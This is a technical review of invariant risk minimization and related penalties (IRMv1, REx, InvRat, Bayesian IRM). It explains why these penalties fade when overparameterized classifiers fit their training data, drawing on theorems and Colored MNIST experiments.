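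Finally, the core signal must be weak enough for the examples to stay nearly perpendicular, yet strong enough to learn. Averaging $N$ examples gives a classifier that predicts new cases well when $r_c^2/\sigma^2$ is large compared with $\sqrt{d/N}$. The examples stay nearly perpendicular when $N r_c^2/\sigma^2$ and $N r_s^2/\sigma^2$ are small compared with $d$. Since $d$ grows much faster than $\sqrt{d}$, both conditions can hold when the dimension is large enough.

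### The invariant separator that the data cannot identify

An invariant classifier that separates the data does exist, with a margin about as large as any, and the third claim is consistent with this. We can construct one by averaging all the examples, each multiplied by its label, and subtracting the average's component along $\mu_s$. The result has no overlap with the spurious direction, and the margins hardly change because this removes only one direction out of $d$. Wald and colleagues analyse the margin of such a separator in an appendix.

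For example, let $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$, $r_c = 1$, $r_s = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 10/\sqrt{d}$. For very large $d$, the formulas above give the following accuracies on new data.

| Classifier | Separates the 900 training examples | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all examples | Yes | about 100% | 99.9% | about 0% |
| The same, minus its component along $\mu_s$ | Yes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
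| Average of the second environment's examples | No | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Both separators have a normalized margin close to $1/\sqrt{900}$, or 0.033, and both predict new examples from the training environments almost perfectly. They differ only in environments outside the training data. Computing the second separator requires $\mu_s$, which the learner does not have.

The learner could estimate $\mu_s$ instead. In this setting, the average of the first environment's examples minus the average of the second's has expected value $\mu_s$. Subtracting a multiple of this estimate from the overall average shrinks the spurious overlap, which vanishes when the multiple is 8/9. But the coefficients of all 800 examples from the first environment are then zero, which leaves the third classifier in the table. Because the estimate is made of training examples, subtracting it also removes the noise that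 allowed the classifier to fit those examples. The resulting classifier is right about 84% of the time on the first environment's training data, the same as on new data.

The Wald theorem applies to any learning rule, including a new penalty, a search over thousands of settings scored on the training data, or a randomized procedure. If the model the rule returns has the stated margin, the rule fails on almost every draw of the directions. The zero-risk proof covers only IRM and three particular penalties, but it holds for any model and any data that the model can fit perfectly, while the Wald theorem needs a particular distribution.

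### The simulation

Wald and colleagues then trained linear models on data from this distribution, with 800 examples from one environment, 100 from the other, $r_c = 1$ and $r_s = 2$. They increased the dimension step by step, adjusted the noise so that $(r_c/\sigma)^2$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, and repeated every run with 15 random seeds. Besides ERM, they ran five methods that are meant to produce invariance or robustness:

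- IRMv1.
- VREx, the variance form of REx.
- MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), which penalizes differences between the distributions of features in different environments.
- CORAL (correlation alignment), which penalizes differences in the features' means and covariances.
- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of the worst training environment instead of the average.

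In low dimension, where the models could not separate the data, all five methods had better robust accuracy than ERM. Their advantage shrank as the dimension grew and they began to fit every training example, and in high dimension IRMv1 coincided with ERM. The two-phase algorithm, which does not separate the data, stayed robust. Since the experiment varied the dimension and the spurious signal remained available throughout, the results support the theorem's explanation that the penalties work as long as there are training errors for them to act on.

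The simulation uses the model that the theorem assumes, so it cannot show whether real data behave this way. It does show IRMv1 converging on the ERM solution, which the theorem does not imply. The theorem implies that all separating methods fail, but not that they fail in the same way.

### Why IRMv1 favours large margins

According to an appendix to the paper, the convergence occurs because the IRMv1 penalty itself favours classifiers with large margins on separable data. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient, $m/(1+e^m)$, falls almost exponentially when its unnormalized margin $m$ is large. At large weight norms, the examples closest to the boundary therefore determine nearly the whole penalty. Lowering the penalty without increasing the weights further requires moving the boundary away from those examples.

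Suppose two classifiers have the same weight norm and each environment has 100 examples. The first classifier has one example at a margin of 20 and all the others so far from the boundary that they contribute nothing to the penalty. The second has every example at a margin of 30. The first classifier's penalty is about $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$, and the second's is about $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$, more than 10,000 times smaller. This comparison is the same whichever classifier uses the spurious feature.

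ERM has the same preference. When the data are separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the separator with the largest margin. This known result also underlies the analysis in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026). In the example above, the first classifier's ordinary loss in the environment with the close example is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. The penalty, even multiplied by $\lambda = 10^4$, is about 12,000 times smaller, so the ordinary loss dominates late in training.

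This also shows that the theorem's margin condition is not unusual for these methods. By the second claim, some separator has a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, so the separator with the largest margin does too, and the third claim applies to it.

### What the theorem depends on

The learner must not know the directions in advance. For any fixed $\mu_s$, a rule that always ignores that direction would be invariant and could also separate the data, so the third claim uses randomly drawn directions. The theorem does not cover a practitioner who knows that the background of a photograph is irrelevant and can remove it. In the model, the only information about which direction is spurious comes from the two environments, and it is too little to use once the classifier must also separate the data.

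The theorem requires a positive margin that is fixed in advance. Wald and colleagues correctly describe their result as covering interpolating rules with an arbitrarily small margin, but the problem on which those rules fail depends on the margin. In the numerical example, a classifier can give each of the first environment's examples a very small coefficient, just enough for a normalized margin of 0.001, and put nearly all its weight on the 100 examples from the second environment. In a high enough dimension, this classifier separates all the training data without knowledge of $\mu_s$, and its accuracy in the worst environment is about 78%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the spurious signal $r_s = 2$ is too weak for the theorem to apply at so small a margin. With $r_s = 7$, the inequality derived above holds at a margin of 0.001, and every separator with that margin has a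 robust error of at least 1/2. So on a given problem, a separator with a very small margin on some training examples may still be tolerably robust. Standard training does not favor such a separator, because it increases the margin.

The theorem says that hard problems exist for every sample size, not that every problem is hard. The subtitle of the 2022 version of Wald and colleagues' paper, *Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance*, fits this result better than the subtitle of the 2023 conference version, *Interpolation and Invariance Are Fundamentally at Odds*.

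A result from September 2026 shows how much depends on the distribution. Holstege and colleagues study linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the internal features of a trained network, and propose whitening the features before fitting. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated, each with variance 1. They propose it because it removes the largest-margin classifier's bias toward directions in which the data vary a lot, where a small weight is enough to produce a large margin. Without whitening, if the spurious feature has the large variance, the classifier relies on it and uses noise features to fit the exceptions, much as the colour network on Colored MNIST memorizes the digits whose colour is wrong.

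Their synthetic data have one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate on a larger scale, and $q$ coordinates of pure noise. The spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Their Theorem 1 gives the limits of the largest-margin classifier on whitened data when there are more noise coordinates than examples. This classifier fits every training example with a margin of exactly 1, but it is close to invariant at the noise level of 0.1 that they use for the core and spurious coordinates. In the limit, the core feature moves its output by about 0.97 in either direction and the spurious feature by about 0.02.

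The two theorems are compatible because the signal is much stronger relative to the noise in the second setting. In the simulations by Holstege and colleagues, the noise coordinates together contribute about 400 to the squared length of an example, however many of them there are. The spurious coordinate contributes 25 per example, but all 1,000 examples vary along the same line, so its contributions add up to 25,000. This direction stands out in the data, and whitening can shrink it. In the high-dimensional limit of the Wald model, the noise in a single example outweighs the spurious signal of the entire training set. The training inputs are then nearly perpendicular and equally long, so whitening has almost nothing to equalize. It would return approximately the average of all the examples, which is the classifier in the first row of the table.

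Whitening also assumes that the features with large variance are the spurious ones, which Holstege and colleagues state as a limitation. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the spurious feature, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over an unprocessed linear probe. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are spurious, the difference was not statistically significant. These probes were regularized and so did not have to separate their training data, which makes the benchmark results weaker evidence about interpolation than the theorem is.

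The proof does not automatically carry over to deep networks. In the proof, the features are fixed and the classifier is a combination of training inputs, whereas a deep network changes its features as it learns. Wald and colleagues leave the nonlinear case to future work. In practice, the closest match to their setting is a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of a large network, particularly when there are more features than training examples.

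Outside classification, however, one theoretical result shows that training can favour the invariant solution without an invariance penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (2024) analyses matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown matrix from linear measurements of it, with an overparameterized model and data from several environments. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one small batch of data at a time, moves towards the invariant solution if every batch comes from a single environment and the steps are large. The spurious part of the signal changes between environments, so successive updates make the model's estimate of it oscillate strongly and prevent it from growing, while the invariant part is the same in every batch. This effect comes from the path of training and disappears if each batch mixes all the environments. The margin argument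 does not apply here because the model predicts measurements rather than classes.

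## What happens to the penalty as networks grow and data shrink

The proofs identify optimal solutions, and the theorem by Wald et al. covers linear classifiers. Neither shows how quickly the penalty fades in a network that learns its own features, or how much of its effect remains. Lin et al. and Zhou et al. measured this on Colored MNIST by varying the number of training images and the width of the network (the number of units in each hidden layer).

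### The penalty during ordinary training

Lin and colleagues tested whether the REx penalty can reveal a network's reliance on colour when the penalty is not part of the loss. They trained three-layer networks with ERM and computed the penalty throughout training. The networks had 64 to 1,024 units per hidden layer, and the training sets had 10,000 or 20,000 images.

They needed a separate measure of that reliance, so they recoloured the test images. Write $s_i$ for the digit shape in test image $i$, $c_i$ for its colour and $\bar{c}_i$ for the other colour. The non-invariant indicator is

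$$\frac{1}{n_{test}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{test}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(s_i, c_i) \neq f(s_i, \bar{c}_i)\big],$$

the share of test images whose predicted class changes when red becomes green or green becomes red. It is 0% for a network that ignores colour and 100% for one that uses nothing else. It does not depend on the labels.

At the start of training, the network uses no features, and both the penalty and the indicator are low. The network then learns colour quickly, and both rise. Next it learns digit shape, and the indicator drops and levels off. Finally, the network begins to memorize its training images, and the penalty falls to zero while the indicator stays at 60–70%. The penalty disappears sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. In the supplement, Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with the IRMv1 penalty on 5,000 and 10,000 images. That penalty also fell to zero, with the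 indicator at 70–80%.

"Zero" here is a reading from a plot whose axis ends at 0.005 or 0.010, where a penalty of 0.00005 would be invisible. With $\lambda = 10^4$, that penalty would add 0.5 to the objective, nearly as much as the shape rule's entire loss. The curves therefore show that the penalty falls far below the ideal colour rule's 0.0075, but not that it would have no influence at that point if heavily weighted.

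### Training with the penalty applied

Lin and colleagues also tracked both quantities while training with IRMv1, REx and InvRat on 10,000 and 20,000 images. All three penalties again decayed to zero, and the indicator ended at 20–40%, so these networks still relied on colour, but much less than the ERM networks did. The penalties evidently steered training towards a different solution before they decayed, but by the end they no longer distinguished these networks from the ERM networks.

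The indicator gives a rough estimate of accuracy if we assume that a network follows colour on every image where recolouring changes its prediction and reads the digit perfectly on the others. Colour gives the correct label for 10% of the test images and shape for 75%, so indicators of 65%, 40% and 20% correspond to accuracies of about 33%, 49% and 62%.

The measured accuracies were lower. With 10,000 images and a width of 390, IRMv1 reached 35.6%, InvRat 34.3% and REx 43.2%. The indicator probably misses part of the damage. A network that has fitted noise in its training labels can misread a digit in the same way whatever its colour, and this kind of error doesn't change the indicator.

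### Fewer training images

In the next experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the width at 390 and reduced the training set from the standard 50,000 images to 5,000. They trained for 1,500 steps and reported the accuracy at the last step, averaged over three random seeds. The oracle is a network trained by ERM on images without the colour cue, so its column shows how much accuracy drops because of the smaller training set alone.

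| Training images | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | InvRat | REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 72.45% | 10.80% | 67.45% | 66.35% | 69.12% |
| 40,000 | 71.61% | 11.03% | 65.25% | 66.61% | 69.10% |
| 30,000 | 70.19% | 11.08% | 63.46% | 61.05% | 66.94% |
| 20,000 | 69.45% | 13.58% | 58.67% | 57.25% | 63.35% |
| 15,000 | 68.11% | 16.22% | 49.51% | 50.04% | 56.50% |
| 10,000 | 66.99% | 18.20% | 35.60% | 34.28% | 43.17% |
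| 5,000 | 64.15% | 21.04% | 26.19% | 25.42% | 32.55% |

IRMv1 loses 41 points over this range, and the oracle loses 8. Most of IRMv1's decline therefore doesn't come from digits being harder to learn from fewer examples. IRMv1 loses about 9 points when the training set shrinks from 50,000 to 20,000 images, and another 23 when it shrinks to 10,000.

ERM's test accuracy rises from 10.8% to 21.0% as the data shrink, but this is a side effect of the test. A network that strictly follows colour classifies only 10% of the test images correctly, so anything that disturbs the colour rule, including memorized noise, moves its accuracy up towards 50%. IRMv1's lead over ERM shrinks from 57 points to 5, and ERM's improvement accounts for 10 of the 52 points lost.

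IRMv1 closes 92% of the gap between ERM and the oracle with 50,000 images, 81% with 20,000, 36% with 10,000 and 12% with 5,000. REx closes 95%, 89%, 51% and 27% at the same sizes. All three penalties weaken together, as the common argument about zero risk would suggest, but REx weakens less than the other two.

### Wider networks

Zhou and colleagues varied the width instead. Their network has three layers of weights and takes 392 input values, so we can compute its parameter count from the width. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST with 50,000 and 20,000 training images.

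| Width | Parameters | ERM, 50,000 | IRMv1, 50,000 | REx, 50,000 | ERM, 20,000 | IRMv1, 20,000 | REx, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29,000 | 14.87% | 59.80% | 58.38% | 23.50% | 55.62% | 51.90% |
| 160 | 89,000 | 20.16% | 68.50% | 68.75% | 25.56% | 62.42% | 62.51% |
| 256 | 167,000 | 21.27% | 66.09% | 69.46% | 24.32% | 53.62% | 62.57% |
| 390 | 306,000 | 22.44% | 63.24% | 68.84% | 25.38% | 47.28% | 56.09% |
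| 512 | 464,000 | 22.85% | 61.86% | 62.38% | 24.76% | 45.73% | 52.08% |
| 640 | 662,000 | 22.57% | 60.21% | 59.11% | 24.83% | 36.80% | 47.43% |

Widening the network hurts IRMv1 much more when data are scarce. With 50,000 images, IRMv1 peaks at a width of 160 and loses 8 points by a width of 640, where it still leads ERM by 38 points. With 20,000 images, it loses 26 points over the same range and leads ERM by 12 points at a width of 640. The oracle improves slightly with width at both sample sizes.

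IRMv1 can do better in a larger network than in the smallest one. At a width of 64, it reaches only 59.8% with 50,000 images, although an oracle of the same size reaches 72.6%. A network this small can read digits well enough, so the difficulty lies in training it with the penalty. Zhou and colleagues attribute such difficulties to poor local minima, which larger networks avoid more easily. Their paper tries to solve the problem that a network large enough to train well is also large enough to overfit.

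Lin and colleagues found the same trend in wider networks with less data. With 10,000 images, REx's accuracy fell from 55.2% at a width of 64 to 32.4% at a width of 1,024.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether colour information remained inside the network. They trained a small second network to predict colour from the features of an IRMv1 network of width 640, using images where colour and label were unrelated. It was right 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than the indicator, because a network can represent colour without using it in its predictions.

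The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trends. At a width of 390 with 20,000 images, IRMv1 scores 58.7% in the Lin table and 47.3% in the Zhou table, while ERM scores 13.6% and 25.4%. Both groups used the same learning rate, the same penalty weight and nearly the same training length, though Zhou and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during training. The 11-point IRMv1 gap between runs with such similar settings is larger than the effect of width with 50,000 images. Neither table gives the spread across random seeds. The two papers also share two authors, Yong Lin and Tong Zhang, so their results are not fully independent.

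### Why the penalty can fade before the fit is perfect

This happened without a perfect fit. The IRMv1 network that scored 35.6% at test had a training accuracy of 86.4% on 10,000 images, so it misclassified about 1,360 of them. Each misclassified image contributes at least $\ln 2$ to the logistic loss, so the average loss was at least 0.094, well above the zero risk that the proof assumes.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* generalizes the earlier bound for the squared loss. The squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total training loss and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change when the classifier is rescaled. This bound cannot explain the 86% case, because a loss of 0.094 or more allows a penalty that would be very large when multiplied by $\lambda = 10^4$.

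The penalty can also be small without a low loss. The colour rule has a positive penalty because it is wrong more often in one environment than in the other. Suppose each environment has 5,000 training images, and colour contradicts the label for 1,000 images in the first and 500 in the second. If a network follows colour but memorizes just 500 of the exceptions in the first environment, it is right for exactly 90% of the images in both. If it also assigns 90% confidence to every prediction, its IRMv1 gradients are zero, its two risks are equal, and neither environment would benefit from its own classifier.

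So memorizing 5% of the training set is enough to remove all three penalties. This network's loss is 0.325, against 0.562 for the shape rule, so its total is lower at any $\lambda$. On new images it predicts from colour and scores 10% in the test environment. The trained networks may not work in exactly this way, but this example shows that a network can have a training accuracy of around 90% and a penalty of zero.

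Training accuracies on Full Colored MNIST suggest that the penalty may even encourage memorization. This version of the test has ten classes instead of two, and a fifth of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label in 99.9% of the images in one training environment and 70% in the other. No rule can exceed about 85% training accuracy without memorization. In the runs by Zhou and colleagues with 50,000 images, IRMv1's training accuracy rose from 77.0% at a width of 64 to 89.8% at a width of 640, where ERM reached 86.9%. IRMv1's test accuracy peaked at 65.0% at a width of 256 and then fell to 57.5%. A wide network that follows colour can avoid a large penalty by memorizing the exceptions, and ERM gives it less incentive to do so.

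### Partial collapse in larger networks

IRMv1 can outperform ERM even on a network whose parameter count suggests it should do worse than any of these. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, has over ten million parameters, or more than 200 for each image in the usual Colored MNIST training set. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, IRMv1 with a ResNet-18 reached 64.7% on Colored MNIST, against 30.9% for ERM, even though its training penalty approached zero over the last 50 epochs. On a version with pictures of clothing instead of digits, it reached 74.3% against 28.4%.

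The same experiments give direct evidence that a low training penalty can mislead. Two modified penalties, designed to imitate more varied environments, left the IRMv1 penalty on the training data higher than plain IRMv1 did, but they scored 68.1% and 66.8% at test, compared with 64.7% for plain IRMv1.

Lin and colleagues used ResNet-18 on two harder tests. In ColoredObject, the network must recognize objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds. In CifarMnist, each image pairs a small photograph, which determines the label before noise is added, with a handwritten digit, the spurious feature. The background or digit matches the label in 99.9% of the images in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% at test.

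| Test | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | REx | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredObject | 85.3% | 49.8% | 71.4% | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| CifarMnist | 83.7% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

IRMv1 closes 61% of the gap between ERM and the oracle on ColoredObject and 27% on CifarMnist. The network is the same in both cases, so the extent of the collapse also depends on the task. IRMv1 coincided with ERM in the linear simulation by Wald and colleagues once the dimension was high enough, but it did not do so completely in any of the neural-network runs described here.

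Some of the remaining advantage may depend on when training stopped. Lin and colleagues stopped their Colored MNIST accuracy runs at step 1,500, whereas their plots of the penalty under ERM continue to step 2,000 or 4,000. With longer training, the network might have fitted more of the training set, and IRMv1's lead might have shrunk further. The default weight decay in these runs would counteract this effect by making a complete fit harder.

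### A regression that cannot memorize

Lin and colleagues also report a synthetic regression in which the invariance methods perform worse with less data. Memorization cannot be the reason there, because the model is linear and its four weights, for two invariant inputs $X_1$ and two spurious inputs $X_2$, cannot reproduce 500 noisy labels.

The target $Y$ is the sum of the two invariant inputs plus noise of variance 1. Each spurious input is $Y$ plus more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first training environment, 1.0 in the second and 9.9 at test. A calculation from this description gives ERM a combined weight of 0.76 on the spurious inputs and a test error of 28.5, close to the measured 28.40. The table gives the mean squared error at test.

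| Training examples | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | REx | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 28.40 | 2.15 | 5.55 | 2.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 27.22 | 4.31 | 8.65 | 4.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 30.32 | 8.76 | 15.40 | 9.03 |
| 500 | 1.02 | 28.66 | 13.75 | 15.12 | 13.66 |

The errors of the oracle and ERM hardly change, so 500 examples are enough to estimate the ordinary loss. But IRMv1's error rises more than sixfold. The measured errors imply that IRMv1's combined weight on the spurious inputs grew from about 0.17 to about 0.5.

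The likely cause is noise in the estimated penalty. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) points out that the IRM penalty contains squares of expectations, so it is not a plain average over examples and needs an estimator of its own. If $g$ is the true gradient in an environment and $\hat{g}$ is the gradient averaged over $n_e$ examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}^2] = g^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_i)}{n_e},$$

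where $g_i$ is the contribution of a single example. Even the perfectly invariant rule, with $g = 0$, therefore has a positive penalty on a finite sample. In this regression the variance is 8. With 250 examples per environment, the expected penalty is 0.032, and multiplying by $\lambda = 10^4$ gives 320, against a loss of 1. With 2,500 examples it gives 32.

A strong penalty then favors models that cancel the noise, and putting weight on $X_2$ is one way to do so. With unlimited data, the two gradients can both be zero only if the weights on $X_2$ are zero, because these weights make the gradients differ. In a sample, the gradients of the invariant rule differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 for 250 examples per environment and 0.08 for 2,500. When the difference has the right sign, a combined weight on $X_2$ of about 0.58 for the smaller sample or 0.33 for the larger one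 cancels it. These rough values are of the same order as the weights that the measured errors imply.

This makes the Colored MNIST results harder to interpret. With 5,000 images, the shape rule's expected penalty is about 0.00009 per environment, or 0.9 after multiplication by $\lambda$, which exceeds its loss of 0.562. Shrinking the data set makes memorization easier and the penalty noisier, so the sample-size sweep cannot separate the two causes. The width sweep keeps the number of images fixed, so the noise in any given rule's penalty is the same at every width. IRMv1's fall from 62.4% to 36.8% with 20,000 images must therefore come from the network. Memorization is the natural explanation, although a wider network also has more ways to cancel noise and follows a different path through training.

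IRMv1 can also fail without memorization when the training environments are similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports another linear regression, with ten weights, in which a scale parameter distinguishes the environments. The mean squared error of the weights on the invariant inputs was 0.49 with scales of 0.2 and 2, 0.80 with 0.2 and 1, and 1.42 with 0.2 and 0.6. The last error is worse than setting all those weights to zero would give. The Colored MNIST sweeps hold the difference between environments constant, so similarity does not explain their trends, but it could add to the failures on other data.

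### Small classifiers with plenty of data

If capacity is the main problem, IRMv1 should work well when the trained part of the model is small and the data are plentiful. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this situation for a different purpose in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They froze the weights of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features. The training sets had between 70,000 and 101,000 texts, too many for the classifier to memorize.

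They created spurious cues in three ways on each of three text-classification tasks. One method, which resembles Colored MNIST, inserts a word that agrees with the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none at test. IRMv1 beat ERM under the shifted test conditions in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On book reviews with the inserted word, IRMv1 reached 67.2% accuracy and ERM 11.7%. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

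The result also held on smaller datasets. One task was to predict professions from biographies, with gender as the spurious feature and at least 1,000 examples in each training environment. IRMv1 raised average test accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%.

These experiments do not vary the size of the classifier, so they cannot show where the advantage would end. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that extra capacity may let a model satisfy the penalty without generalizing better, and they leave fully fine-tuned language models to future work. Even so, the results conflict with Arjovsky and colleagues' hope that invariance could help with overparameterization, and with the advice in their closing dialogue to fall back on ERM for low-capacity problems. In the measurements, IRMv1 did best with enough data and moderate capacity, and its advantage shrank as data became scarce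 and networks grew.

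## Averaging the penalty over a distribution of classifiers

IRMv1, REx and InvRat all evaluate a single shared classifier on the training data, and all three penalties fall to zero when that classifier fits the data perfectly. Lin and colleagues propose Bayesian IRM (BIRM) as a remedy, which evaluates a probability distribution over classifiers instead. They argue that a single classifier is an unstable estimate when data are scarce and that a distribution is less prone to overfitting.

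### The objective

For fixed features $\Phi$, Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the classifier $w$, here a Gaussian centred at zero, and updates it on the data. The resulting distribution, the posterior, gives more probability to classifiers that fit the data well. BIRM uses a shared posterior $q$ from the pooled data and a separate posterior $q^e$ from each environment's data alone. Each $q^e$ should be close to $q$ if the features are invariant, whereas the posteriors should differ if the features are spurious.

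Let $L^e(w)$ be the negative log likelihood of environment $e$, which for classification is the cross-entropy summed over its examples. BIRM chooses the features that minimize

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\, L^e(w) + \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\, L^e(w) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q^e}\, L^e(w) \big) \Big].$$

The term after $\lambda$ is the InvRat gap with each loss averaged over a distribution.

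Exact posteriors are too expensive to compute for large models, so Lin and colleagues use variational inference. They consider only Gaussian distributions with independent coordinates and pick the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q'}\big[-L^e(w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q' \,\|\, p_0\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q'$ is from it. The likelihood pulls the distribution towards classifiers that fit the data, and the divergence pulls it back towards the prior. With few examples, the prior has more influence and the distribution stays wide.

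### One training step

Each step of the algorithm has five parts.

1. Draw a batch of data from every environment and compute its features.
2. Update the shared posterior on all the batches together.
3. For each environment, approximate its posterior by moving the shared mean one gradient step towards a better fit there, with the variance unchanged.
4. Draw random classifiers from the shared and environment posteriors and compute the objective from their losses.
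5. Update the feature extractor to lower the objective.

Part 3 avoids solving a separate variational problem for every environment at every step. Lin and colleagues took the idea from MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a method that prepares models to adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. If $\mu$ is the shared mean, the mean for environment $e$ is

$$\mu^e = \mu - \eta\, \nabla_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\, L^e(w),$$

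with a step size $\eta$ of 1 in their formula. Their printed version has the minus sign in front of the gradient of the log likelihood, which would make the fit worse. Their text calls the update gradient descent, so the version above uses the gradient of the loss.

Part 4 needs many draws if the classifiers are independent. For example, suppose the Colored MNIST colour rule is used with a scalar classifier that has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The rule's gradient is about 0.087 per example, so a step of size 1 gives a true gap of about 0.0075. With one independent draw from each posterior, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is larger than the true gap. Reducing this standard deviation to a tenth of the true gap would take about 270 draws.

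Lin and colleagues therefore use the same random numbers for both classifiers, so that $w = \mu + s\epsilon$ and $w^e = \mu^e + s\epsilon$ with a common $\epsilon$. Most of the noise then cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the estimate from a single shared draw has a standard deviation of about 0.003. For the shape rule, whose true gap is zero, independent draws still leave noise of about 0.002, or about 20 when multiplied by $\lambda = 10^4$, while shared draws leave none. Propositions 3 and 4 of the paper show that, for invariant features, the variance of a penalty estimated from $K$ independent draws tends to a constant divided by $K$ as the data grow, while with shared draws it tends to zero.

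Lin and colleagues suggest simplifying the implementation further by fixing the mean of $w$ at 1 and treating its variance as a hyperparameter, tuned by trial. This follows the IRMv1 argument that a scalar classifier is enough to monitor invariance. The distribution is then no longer strictly a posterior. For the shape rule, if we ignore the prior, the posterior standard deviation of the multiplier would be only about 0.013 with 25,000 images per environment and about 0.042 with 2,500.

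### The relation to IRMv1

With the one-step approximation, the BIRM penalty is, to first order, the IRMv1 penalty on a smoothed loss. This is a calculation from the paper's formulas, not a result that the paper states. Define the smoothed loss as the average over noisy classifiers:

$$\bar{L}^e(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[ L^e(\mu + s\epsilon) \big].$$

The shared and environment posteriors have the same variance and differ only in their means, so the penalty is

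$$\bar{L}^e(\mu) - \bar{L}^e\big(\mu - \eta \nabla \bar{L}^e(\mu)\big) = \eta\, \big\| \nabla \bar{L}^e(\mu) \big\|^2 + O(\eta^2).$$

This is the same expansion that connects InvRat to IRMv1, with $\bar{L}^e$ in place of $L^e$. For the shape rule with a per-example loss and a step size of 1, the next term in the expansion changes the result by about 11%.

An independent implementation in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) matches this reading. It computes BIRM as the IRMv1 loss averaged over five noisy draws of the parameters, with a noise standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.2.

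The choice of loss determines what the smoothing does. For the squared loss and a multiplier with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big\langle \big((\mu + s\epsilon) f - y\big)^2 \big\rangle = \big\langle (\mu f - y)^2 \big\rangle + s^2 \langle f^2 \rangle .$$

The added term does not depend on $\mu$, so the gradient is the same as without noise. On regression problems, the averaged penalty is therefore identical to the ordinary one. The noise affects only the expected loss, where it favours smaller outputs.

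For the logistic loss the gradient does change, because the loss curves more sharply near the decision boundary than far from it. Draws that shrink the outputs raise the loss more than draws that enlarge them lower it. Using only a few draws also adds noise to the gradient, which the penalty then squares. With five draws, a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\lambda = 10^4$, this noise adds about 1.0 to the shape rule's loss of 0.562, but only about 0.002 to the loss of a network that gives every training example a margin of 10. Sampling noise alone therefore raises the loss of the shape rule more than that of the confident fit.

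### Whether the penalty can still vanish

With a small change, the zero-risk argument also covers BIRM. The loss under $q^e$ cannot be negative, so the penalty in environment $e$ is at most the expected loss under $q$. If every classifier that is likely under $q$ fits the training data almost perfectly, the penalty is near zero whatever features the network uses. The gradient bound from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* also applies, because the smoothed loss is non-negative too. Under BIRM, a trivial solution has to work for a whole range of classifiers instead of one, but such solutions are still possible.

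The range is also narrow because Lin and colleagues put a distribution on the classifier but not on the feature extractor. A network can memorize its exceptions in the extractor, where there is no noise, and pass large, correct outputs to the classifier. Multiplying these outputs by 0.8 or 1.2 doesn't change any predictions.

The table gives the squared gradient of the smoothed logistic loss, multiplied by $10^4$, when every training example has the same margin.

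| Margin of every example | No noise | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Noise slows the penalty's decline but does not stop it. At $\lambda = 10^4$, a colour network that has memorized its exceptions needs margins of about 8.4 to have a lower total than the shape rule when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with about 6.8 without noise.

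With much wider noise, such as a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the draws are negative and reverse every prediction. The figure in the table would then be about 900 at a margin of 10 and 2,400 at a margin of 20, so scaling up the network's outputs no longer removes the penalty. Wide noise therefore penalizes a perfect fit but not the shape rule, which can still have a zero gradient because its errors offset its correct predictions.

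Partial memorization avoids even this. The network that follows colour and has memorized 500 exceptions in the first environment is right for 90% of the images in both environments. Its outputs have the same relation to the labels in both, so any distribution over multipliers gives the same loss in each. At a suitable output scale, the gradient is zero in each environment, however wide the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected loss of this network is about 0.4, against 0.6 for the shape rule, and its BIRM objective is also lower.

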